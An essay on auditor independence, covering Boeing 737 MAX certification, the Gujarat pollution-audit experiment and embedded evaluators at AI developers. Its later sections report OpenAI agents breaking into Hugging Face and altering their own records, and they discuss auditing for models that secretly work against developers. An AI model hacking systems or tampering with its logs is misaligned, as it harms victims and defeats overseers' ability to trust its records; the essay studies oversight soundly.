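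Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, a flight-control program called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down. A House of Representatives committee investigated for 18 months. Staff of the Democratic majority wrote its final report, according to the House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). The report's emphasis is therefore partly political, but the committee documented specific events.

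The House Transportation Committee found several cases in which authorized representatives failed to give the FAA important safety information, according to AirInsight. In 2016 one of them raised concerns inside Boeing that never reached the FAA and didn't lead to an adequate design change. The committee also found that FAA managers overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's urging, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's *Final Committee Report* has a whole chapter on pressure from the production schedule.

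Boeing knew that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS failure in a simulator, while federal guidelines assume a response within four. According to Business Jet Traveler, the committee called Boeing's failure to disclose this inexcusable but acknowledged that the company had no duty to do so. Boeing did admit to prosecutors in January 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, though a jury later acquitted the only one who stood trial.

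People still disagree about how much of the blame belongs to delegation. The committee saw an inherent conflict of interest in delegation. Good Morning America reported that the head of the FAA, Stephen Dickson, told Congress the certification system wasn't broken, though he accepted that it could improve. The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, complained that the aircraft "was compliant and not safe". If he was right, the rules were also at fault, and a fully independent inspector who applied them might have approved the same design.

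### When a bribe is possible

In 1986 the economist Jean Tirole published a model of an owner who hires a supervisor to watch a worker. The supervisor may find evidence that the worker wants to hide, and the worker can pay her to suppress it. An inspector and an auditee can make the same bargain.

Suppose an inspector has found a violation. Let C be what an honest report would cost the auditee, r the probability that somebody later exposes a false report, and L what the inspector would then lose. A false report saves the auditee (1 − r)C on average, because the violation may still come out. It costs the inspector rL on average. Some bribe will leave both of them better off whenever

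(1 − r)C > rL.

In the earlier example, a violation brings a gain of 10 and a fine of 90. An honest report costs the auditee 100, because it pays the fine and loses the gain. If a false report has a 10% chance of being discovered, and the inspector would then lose 300 in pay, pension and penalties, she needs a bribe of at least 30 to cover her risk. The auditee will pay up to 90. If they settle on the midpoint, the bribe is 60. The table shows what happens if the legislature raises the fine to 190 and changes nothing else.

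| | Fine of 90 | Fine of 190 |
|---|---|---|
| Least the inspector will accept | 30 | 30 |
| Most the auditee will pay | 90 | 180 |
| Bribe, if they split the difference | 60 | 105 |
| Detection probability that deters, with an honest inspector | 10% | 5% |
| Detection probability that deters, with a bribed one | 14% | 8% |

The heavier fine raises the bribe by three-quarters. It still deters more than the lighter one, because an auditee who expects to pay a large bribe also has a reason to comply, but corruption weakens this effect. The heavier fine can also corrupt inspectors who were honest before. An inspector who would need another 70 to act against her conscience won't accept less than 100. No auditee would pay that much under the lighter fine, but an auditee facing the heavier one would.

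Mookherjee and Png (1995), in *Corruptible Law Enforcers*, found that punishing corrupt inspectors more heavily can make matters worse. In their model, an inspector monitors a factory's pollution and decides how hard to look. She looks partly because she may collect a bribe if she finds something. A heavier penalty for corruption makes the bribe less attractive, so she may look less, and the factory may then pollute more. Mookherjee and Png still conclude that bribery is an inefficient way to motivate inspectors and that society should eliminate it.

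One way to do so is to pay the inspector more for reporting than the auditee would pay for silence. The Muwatin Institute's *Corruptible Law Enforcers* summarises their advice this way. In the example, the reward would have to exceed 60 per violation under the lighter fine and 150 under the heavier one. Rewards that large give an inspector a motive to invent violations, or to threaten an honest auditee with a false report.

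An overseer can be compromised without a cash bribe. Staff at the PCAOB hoped for jobs, and an auditor who depends on a client's fees may keep quiet without being offered anything. In Moscow, the government that wanted the false reports also controlled the laboratory director's career. Someone in his position may suffer for being honest, so the expected punishment for lying must be heavier still.

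### Defences and what they cost

A bribe is possible only if the auditee saves more from a false report than the inspector expects to lose by filing it. An overseer can therefore prevent bribery by making false reports more likely to be discovered or by increasing the number of people the auditee must pay.

| Defence | Main cost | Case it could have exposed or prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Separated duties | More staff and slower work | The KPMG leak, if fewer people had known the list |
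| Split samples | A second bottle and years of secure storage | Moscow in 2012, if someone had opened the B bottles |
| A second laboratory | Shipping, a repeat analysis and urine that nobody can use again | Moscow's false negatives |
| Rotation of staff | Lost expertise | Long-standing ties at the IAAF |
| Duplicate records held elsewhere | Storage, and more places from which private data can leak | Deletions from the Moscow database |
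| An overseer of the overseers | Another body that somebody has to check | Delayed passport cases, and concerns that Boeing's representatives kept from the FAA |

Separating duties among several inspectors makes bribery more expensive if all of them must agree to lie, because the auditee has to pay each one. In the example, each inspector needs at least 30 and the auditee will pay at most 90 in total, so it can't bribe four. With the heavier fine, it could bribe six. This protection disappears if the inspectors have the same boss. Russia's rules separated the laboratory from the agency that knew the athletes' names, but the deputy minister could get what he wanted from both.

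**A second laboratory.** A few random checks can be enough to expose a dishonest laboratory if it lies often. If WADA had sent a random 1% of the Moscow laboratory's negative samples abroad for retesting, the chance of missing all 500 or so false ones would have been less than 1% (0.99⁵⁰⁰). This assumes that WADA took the bottles before anyone could change their contents and that the foreign laboratory could recognise the drugs. An ordinary repeat test would have missed the Sochi swaps because the substituted urine was clean, so somebody had to examine the bottles as well. The IOC later combined re-analysis of the Sochi samples with forensic examination, according to its *Sochi 2014 re-analysis and investigations*.

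**Rotation.** Moving inspectors between auditees gives them less time to form a corrupt relationship, and a term limit would have shortened Diack's 16 years in office. But an inspector who knows she will soon move on may start looking for her next job among the firms she inspects, as some of the PCAOB's staff did. Rotation works better with a waiting period before she may join an auditee, although the waiting period makes good inspectors harder to hire. Rotation would not have helped in Moscow, where a new director would have received the same orders.

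WADA obtained the second copy of the Moscow database only because an insider risked supplying it. If laboratories had been required to send a copy abroad every night, WADA could have detected later deletions without a whistleblower, but not results that staff had falsified when they first entered them. Cryptographic commitments can reduce the loss of privacy because they let an outside body detect later changes to a file without receiving its contents.

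**An overseer of the overseers.** The inspector is now in the auditee's position, and the arithmetic of deterrence applies to her. Rearranging the condition for a bribe shows that she has no reason to accept one when

r > C/(C + L).

This has the same form as Becker's threshold for the original violation. False reports must have more than a 25% chance of being discovered under the lighter fine, and more than 40% under the heavier one. A legislature that raises fines should therefore also fund more back-checks, which can be simple. WADA could have required the IAAF to log the date of each expert opinion on a passport and to explain every case that had not progressed after a few months. FAA engineers could have repeated a random sample of the approvals that Boeing's representatives gave, and asked the representatives directly about their concerns.

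A low rate of back-checks will eventually expose an inspector who lies regularly, though she may have collected many bribes by then. If each false report has a 2% chance of being discovered, there is a 33% chance that at least one of twenty will be (1 − 0.98²⁰). The people who do the back-checks can also be corrupted, and so can anyone added to check them. It helps more if the back-checkers answer to a different authority, as the French police did when they investigated the IAAF.

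## Who chooses and pays the auditor

The inspector in the bribery example needed a bribe of at least 30 to file a false report, because she had a 10% chance of being exposed and losing 300. Suppose she is instead a private auditor whom the auditee hires afresh each year. She makes a profit of 10 a year from this client and expects to keep it for four more years, unless she writes an adverse report. An honest adverse report would lose her 40 in profits, which is more than the 30 she would lose on average by lying, so she is better off filing a false report even without a bribe.

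Leniency can spread even if every auditor is honest, because auditors read ambiguous evidence differently and firms can replace the strict ones. Suppose that 100 firms are breaking a rule, that half of the auditors are strict enough to report them, and that each firm that is reported picks a new auditor at random. Strict auditors have 50 of the firms in the first year, 25 in the second, about 13 in the third and about six in the fourth, so by the fourth year 94% of the violators get a clean report.

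### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Starting in 1996, many high-polluting plants in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, needed a yearly pollution audit. Each plant chose and paid a private firm, which visited three times a year to measure pollutants in the air and water. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that changed this arrangement.

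Some auditors evidently weren't taking the readings they reported, even though the rules seemed strict. The state regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off any that filed false reports, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost around 40,000.

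The researchers worked with the regulator and included all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a reformed system and left 240 under the old one. Each plant in the reformed group got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough for proper measurements and a modest profit.

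Engineering colleges then carried out *back-checks*, repeat measurements that test whether the first inspector reported truthfully. They returned unannounced to a random 20% of the sites, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. If an auditor invented readings at ten plants, there was therefore an 89% chance that the colleges would check at least one of them (1 − 0.8¹⁰). In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy, with the most accurate half of the auditors receiving 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

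Towards the end, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare reports with measurements in both groups.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely passed | 29% | about 5% |

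"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a reading passes without looking suspiciously good. Under the old system, auditors reported 7% of dust readings above the limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still reported too many readings just below the limit.

Some audit firms worked in both groups at once (15 of the 34 firms in the second year). The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant in the reformed group than at one in the other group. The improvement therefore can't have come only from better auditors joining the scheme. Most of these firms could measure pollution properly and did so when they had a financial incentive to.

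Plants also polluted less under the reform. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups, including those that had never submitted an audit. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group, mainly because of cleaner waste water. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of this difference, which falls to 0.11 when the top 1% of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those extreme readings were genuine.

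The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. Plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report, which explains this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold.

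### Which part of the reform worked

Every plant in the reformed group got random assignment, central payment, a higher fee and back-checks together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. In the example of the auditor who stands to lose 40, taking away the client's power to rehire her would be enough to make lying unprofitable. Raising the risk of exposure from 10% to 20% would also be enough, because a lie would then cost her 60 on average. If both changes were made at once, an observer couldn't tell which one made her honest.

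Duflo and colleagues argue that higher fees, back-checks and random assignment depended on one another. An auditor could take a higher fee and still invent her readings if nobody checked them. With back-checks alone, she would still want a reputation for leniency, because plants would choose whom to hire. Random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking the measurements.

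The evidence on two of the parts is weaker. When the accuracy bonuses began, the pollution reported by auditors in the reformed group rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group. The researchers hadn't randomised the timing, so something else could have changed at the start of that year, but the bonuses are the most likely cause. Under the old system, auditors who had recently been back-checked at one plant also became more accurate at others, apparently because they realised that they could be checked.

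The experiment doesn't show who should pay into the central pool, because the researchers raised the money themselves. It also lasted only two years, and auditors might eventually have started colluding with the colleges that checked them. In each year, about 30% of the plants in the reformed group submitted no audit, and a better auditor can't report on a plant that avoids being audited.

### Credit ratings and the collapse of FTX

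Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks packaged loans into securities and paid credit rating agencies to grade their risk. Scholl recounts in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that a bank that didn't get the top grade could go to a more accommodating agency. The government had certified the agencies, as Gujarat had certified its auditors. Any penalty for an inflated rating was years away and never threatened an agency's survival, while an agency that refused to give the top grade would have lost business immediately.

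The crash had many causes, so it is poor evidence about the effect of payment alone. Strobl and Xia (2011), whom Duflo and colleagues cite, provide more direct evidence. They compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, and its accountants later faced a fine of $745,000, according to Scholl. The fine doesn't prove that they were lenient to keep FTX's business, since incompetent accountants could have failed too. But an auditor who expects such a small fine has little reason to risk losing a large client by reporting problems. The threat of a ruined reputation can be a stronger deterrent. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron, lost its customers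 after Enron's fraud came out. Scholl adds that governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because they worry about how few would remain.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. These *embedded evaluators* can follow how a developer trains and uses its models, whereas most earlier outside evaluators tested a model shortly before its release. The pledges didn't settle who would pay the evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes the field as a handful of small, mostly nonprofit groups, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce.

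In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated and had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

METR declined payment from OpenAI for that investigation. Working without a fee removes one reason to be lenient, but an evaluator that wants to study the most advanced models still needs developers to invite it back. Future access can matter as much to a nonprofit as future profits do to a commercial auditor. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her they have to be careful for this reason. METR's Rif Saurous described this "soft pressure" to the California Senate.

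Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. It will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators objected to such arrangements in an open letter, arguing that an embedded evaluator shouldn't have other significant business with the developer. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that evaluators are supposed to hold no shares in the developer and receive no funding from it. Accenture wouldn't meet the funding condition. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

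In October Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to the resident inspectors whom regulators place in large banks. The METR employees resemble those inspectors in their daily presence, but Anthropic chose METR, whereas a bank doesn't choose its own examiner.

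OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for disclosing conflicts of interest and for cooling-off periods. The agreements are narrower than Anthropic's with METR, and their terms vary by evaluator.

| Evaluator | Task | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The company's risks, incidents and safety practices | METR, subject to narrow redactions that it can dispute publicly |
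| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic, which must approve publication |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Apollo, but it must prove independently anything staff tell it that OpenAI won't confirm |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Transluce, except for results about models used only inside OpenAI |
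| Goodfire at OpenAI | Problems that arise during training | Goodfire plans to publish findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's fourth agreement, with METR, covers misbehaviour in a single large training run. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. A developer that chooses the questions can get a reassuring report even from a strict and honest evaluator. thezvi also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

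Critics say these terms fall well short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The terms do let Apollo explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm something its staff have told Apollo, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Readers can then at least see where the evaluation was limited.

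Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, proposes that companies and governments pool the money for evaluators, an idea that Anthropic has endorsed. The Gujarat study suggests that a pool won't be enough if the developer still chooses the evaluator. Duflo and colleagues warn that plants would have kept shopping for favourable auditors if auditors had been paid centrally without being randomly assigned. In November, experts advising California's governor proposed that the state assign the auditors.

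### Licensed private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed in 2023 that governments license private organisations to check AI developers. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, advocates a similar plan. In Scholl's summary, the government would set safety outcomes, and licensed verifiers would judge whether developers met them. A developer that joined would gain some protection from lawsuits, and a verifier that failed to secure those outcomes could lose its licence. In Hadfield and Clark's version, the verifier could also penalise the developer.

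Supporters argue that private verifiers can recruit specialists and revise their tests faster than a government agency. Competition should also reward verifiers who find better ways to measure safety. Freedman hopes private verification would keep technical findings separate from political decisions about what to do with them.

Scholl expects verifiers to compete on speed and price while checking as little as the government allows. He points out that someone buying a building usually wants strict fire rules, because she could lose the building in a fire. But some customers of an AI company might prefer a verifier that demanded little, since much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people.

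The evidence from Gujarat supports Scholl's main objection. Auditors there could lose their licences and still falsely passed 29% of readings. Judging verifiers by outcomes would be even harder when the outcome is a rare catastrophe. If a lax verifier let its clients run a combined 5% risk of catastrophe each year, it would still have a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of going ten years without one and keeping its licence.

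But Scholl goes too far when he argues that assigning verifiers at random would destroy their incentive to innovate. In the reformed group, Gujarat's auditors couldn't compete for plants, yet the bonuses made them compete on accuracy. An AI regulator could similarly give more work to verifiers whose findings matched the back-checks.

Copying the reform for AI audits would still be difficult. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, whereas the main AI evaluators are few and specialise in different problems, so a random draw would often produce a team with the wrong skills. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where they need time to learn a client's business. Auditors of AI developers would need that time, but longer assignments would also give the two sides time to grow close.

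Back-checking an AI audit is also harder than back-checking a measurement of chimney emissions. A second team can expose invented results by repeating a test on the same model, but the two teams can honestly disagree about whether the model is safe to release.

### Which audits public bodies should run

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues studied who carries out audits in nine regulated fields, including aircraft certification, medical software, company accounts and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. They found that public bodies tended to do more of the auditing themselves where the risks were severe or uncertain, the checks were costly and the information was sensitive. Private auditors did most of the work where there were many firms to audit and the stakes were lower.

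Stein and colleagues turned this pattern into a three-step method. A government first asks how critical an audit is, then who has or could build the staff, skills and access to do it efficiently, and finally which kind of auditor fits both answers. For AI, they recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that examine a model's internal workings. Private auditors could handle company governance, most security audits and standard question-and-answer tests, under public oversight. They estimate that a public body would need hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU. By comparison, Anthropic's agreement with METR and OpenAI's with Apollo involve six evaluators each.

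The nine cases show how governments have divided the work, but Stein and colleagues didn't measure how well each arrangement performs. They place aviation among the fields with heavy public involvement, though Boeing's own employees did part of the checking on the 737 MAX.

Gujarat is also a difficult case for their method. Measuring pollution is a standardised task with well-understood procedures, so the method could have allowed plants to choose their own auditors. Auditors chosen this way did badly, while private auditors whom someone else assigned, paid and checked did much better. Stein and colleagues themselves say that auditors chosen by the auditee are lenient because they want to be chosen again. The government would therefore need to control the choice of auditor, as well as set standards and issue licences, for the audits they would leave to the market.

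The Gujarat case does not show that public inspectors are generally better than private ones. The state's High Court introduced private audits in 1996 because people thought government inspections had failed to enforce the pollution limits. An agency that tests AI models itself would need an outside party to repeat some of its tests.

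## What different kinds of access let an AI auditor see

Gujarat's auditors could measure pollution directly in a plant's chimney. An auditor of an AI developer depends much more on the developer, because nearly all the evidence is on the developer's computers. Assigning auditors independently and paying them a fair fee gives them a reason to report truthfully, but they can report only on what the developer lets them see.

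### Questions, probabilities and weights

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that outside auditors were seeing too little. They used terms from software testing to distinguish several kinds of access.

With *black-box access*, an auditor can only send inputs to a model and see its outputs. If a developer claims that its model refuses to help with cyberattacks, she can check by asking the model for such help in many ways. But she can't try every possible wording, and she can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter in front of it. She also can't rule out that the developer knew her questions and corrected the model's answers only to those, leaving the underlying fault in place.

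*Grey-box access* adds a partial view of the model's computations, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. This helps with rare failures. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an auditor who sends the same request 300 times has only a 3% chance of seeing that answer, but a million users who send it will get the answer about 100 times. An auditor who can see the probabilities can multiply those of the successive words to calculate how likely the answer is without waiting for it to appear, and so verify a claim that it is very unlikely. However, the developer may know that a little extra training would bring back a dangerous skill, and grey-box access gives the auditor no way to find out.

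*White-box access* covers the whole model, including its weights (the numbers set by training) and the intermediate values it computes for each input. The auditor may also *fine-tune* the model, or train it further on her own examples, to test a claim that safety training has removed a dangerous skill. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers almost completely undid a language model's safety training with a small number of harmful examples. But an auditor with full access to one model learns nothing about a second model that the developer has kept from her.

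### Documents, logs and staff

Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box access" for information about how a developer built and uses a model. It includes training data, source code and the results of the developer's own tests. Documents, logs and interviews each support different claims.

| Source | A claim it can verify | What the developer could still hide |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | A committee approved the model before release, as company policy requires | Paperwork that staff completed afterwards |
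| Logs | The developer ran a safety test three times, not thirty | Runs that someone deleted or never recorded |
| Staff interviews | Engineers follow the written procedure in practice | A project that the interviewees don't know about or have agreed not to mention |

Logs are especially useful for detecting selective reporting of test results. An auditor with black-box or even white-box access can repeat a published test, but she can't tell how many unpublished attempts came before it. She can use interviews to learn which logs to ask for, and then check what people told her against those logs.

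The terms for access are not fully standardised. For example, many models write out their reasoning, known as a *chain of thought*, before they answer. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats this text as something auditors with black-box access sometimes get, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts it as grey-box access. Audit reports should therefore list what the auditors could see and do, because the label "grey-box" alone doesn't make this clear.

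### What developers have allowed in practice

When Casper and colleagues surveyed the field in January 2024, developers were not publicly known to have given outside auditors more than black-box access and a few summary documents. Two years later, according to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators still had only black-box access, and rarely got it more than a few weeks before a model's launch. In a few pilots with government institutes and nonprofits, developers also shared chains of thought or some internal documents.

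Even black-box testing often went badly. Developers updated models during an evaluation, which invalidated earlier results, or set such low limits on use that evaluators couldn't run enough tests. They also often declined to promise not to train on the evaluators' questions, and such training could spoil those questions for future audits. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model released in 2025.

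The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues suggest matching the access to the model. Black-box access might be enough for a minor update, while a significant jump in capability would call for grey-box access and a step-change for white-box access. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) proposes a simpler parity rule, which would give outside evaluators the same kinds of access as the developer's own evaluators unless the developer can show they don't need it. Apollo has an interest in getting more access, but a regulator could enforce its rule without deciding which techniques are best, because the developer's own testing would set the standard.

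The employee-level access that METR received at Anthropic in October 2026 goes well beyond what Casper and colleagues found, but it is still voluntary.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues proposed the AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which require more access and more time at each step.

| | AAL-1 (limited) | AAL-2 (moderate) | AAL-3 (high) | AAL-4 (very high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
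| Duration | Typically a few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access | Black-box access to several versions of one system, plus chains of thought and limited internal documents | Grey-box access to key systems, samples of logs, incident records, staff in several departments | White-box access to all models and authority to examine any decision | Level 3 access, plus hardware, facilities and tamper-evident logs |
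| Methods | Private tests, limited attempts to defeat safeguards, a few interviews | Repeating some of the developer's tests, checking that audited and deployed models match | Continuous monitoring, review of major decisions as they happen | Several independent teams, unannounced inspections, hardware checks |
| Estimated cost | $300,000–$600,000 | About $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
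| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps in documents | Negligence, selective test results, policies that staff ignore in the areas examined | Most concealment, undisclosed major training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
| Cannot detect | Intentional concealment, undisclosed systems | Problems outside the sample, long-running concealment, undisclosed training runs | Compromised monitoring equipment, collusion among several parties | Entirely new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |

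The two lower levels assume that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor. At AAL-1, she takes most of what it tells her at face value. At AAL-2, she relies mainly on evidence she has gathered herself, but still assumes that the areas she sampled are typical. A clean report at either level is evidence that the company has not been careless, but it provides very little evidence about covert practices. A reader who thought there was a 5% chance of an undeclared dangerous model should still put it at about 5% after a clean AAL-1 report.

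Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Of the two levels that could expose a determined deceiver, they say AAL-3 appears at least very difficult today and AAL-4 appears infeasible. They think that with enough investment AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but they mark both dates as uncertain.

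The entries for what each level can detect are expert judgements, not measured detection rates. The costs are also loose estimates, but an AAL-2 audit might cost about as much as Illinois's maximum fine for a first failure to get audited.

### Right about the model, wrong about the company

An auditor can examine a system competently and still mislead people about the company that built it. Brundage and colleagues call this an *abstraction error*, a wrong conclusion reached by treating one part of a company as if it represented the whole.

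Suppose a company sells a chatbot that can only write text. Auditors test it for six weeks, find that its filters block nearly all requests for help with cyberattacks, and report that its safeguards work. But the company's engineers use another version of the same model that can run commands on the company's servers, and they keep its filters off because the filters interrupt legitimate security work. The auditors left this version out of their report because it was outside the scope of the audit. An insurer who concludes from the report that the company has its cyber risks under control is wrong, even though everything in the report is true. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of error "portfolio blindness".

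Two weeks after the audit, the company lets the public chatbot browse the web and run programs. The weights haven't changed, but the chatbot can now carry out instructions that it could previously only write down. Because of this "configuration drift", the auditors' conclusion no longer holds even for the product they tested.

Although nobody in this example has lied to the auditors, a developer that wanted to hide something could exploit the same gap by offering its best-behaved system for audit.

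Abstraction errors can also arise when parts that are safe separately become dangerous in combination, or when a company protects its public product well but leaves its stored weights poorly secured. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without any of the filters that the auditors had approved.

To avoid these errors, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Each report should state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and the conclusions should lapse when those conditions change. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, examine releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitor product settings continuously. By that standard, the yearly audit in Illinois is frequent enough only for the slowest-changing parts of a company. Finding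 a model that the company never declared also requires compute accounting, which is still technically difficult.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of outside access to a developer's records. It describes what three outside researchers, one of them from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, could examine when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. In that attack, some of OpenAI's agents also altered small parts of their own records.

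OpenAI agreed on 29 July to let them answer seven questions, including which models had taken part and whether the agents had concealed their actions. They had planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for six days in total. They received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted.

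The investigators found that about 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model whose cyber filters OpenAI had switched off for the test. An audit limited to OpenAI's public products, with their normal filters, would not have covered either configuration that caused the harm.

The return visits made the evidence much more complete. At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader search. To check for gaps, the investigators took a random sample of 100 messages and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant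 messages. A sample of 100 is large enough for this check, because if 5% of the messages had come from agents missing from the transcripts, the sample would have included at least one such message 99.4% of the time.

OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so comparing them could reveal a careless omission but not one made consistently in both. There was less evidence from outside OpenAI, though Hugging Face's own account confirmed the date the attack ended.

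METR was open about other limits:

- OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident and the later compromise of its own systems were all out of scope.
- The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. It made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and they couldn't exclude that it had misled them.
- They found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts and couldn't rule out others that were harder to spot.
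- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR stated that, except where the report noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing further that was important to the conclusions.
- METR acknowledged that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this had influenced some of its decisions in drafting and editing the report. It stood by its findings.

The investigation is hard to place on the AAL scale. The investigators saw raw reasoning and spoke to staff, which is more access than many evaluators have had, but they had six days, while an AAL-1 audit typically takes weeks. They also used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. That is as much as Brundage and colleagues estimate for an entire AAL-1 audit, so their estimates may be too low for incidents that produce this much data.

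The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. It would also examine how the behaviour arose in training and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR and Redwood could not address either question in six days under the terms they had agreed.

### Why developers resist deep access

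Developers have serious reasons to limit what outsiders see. A competitor who learned how a company trains its models could save years of research. According to Charnock and colleagues, even the word probabilities that come with grey-box access can let someone work out details of a model's size and design. An evaluator who works for several companies may also accidentally carry knowledge from one to another.

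Theft of the weights would be worse, because the thief would have the model itself. An auditor may also need a version of the model without its safeguards, or details of how the filters work, either of which would be useful to an attacker. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier AI companies have already had research secrets stolen.

Logs can contain customers' private conversations, and privacy law may restrict who can read them. Export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing some of the material. Deep access also takes up the time of the developer's staff, who have to prepare records, supervise visitors and answer questions.

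Some companies have even claimed that auditors don't need deep access. In 2021, when the EU was drafting its AI Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as checking its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Reading code is a poor way to predict what a large model will do, but checking inputs and outputs can't show how many times the developer ran a test before publishing the result, or whether the developer has another model.

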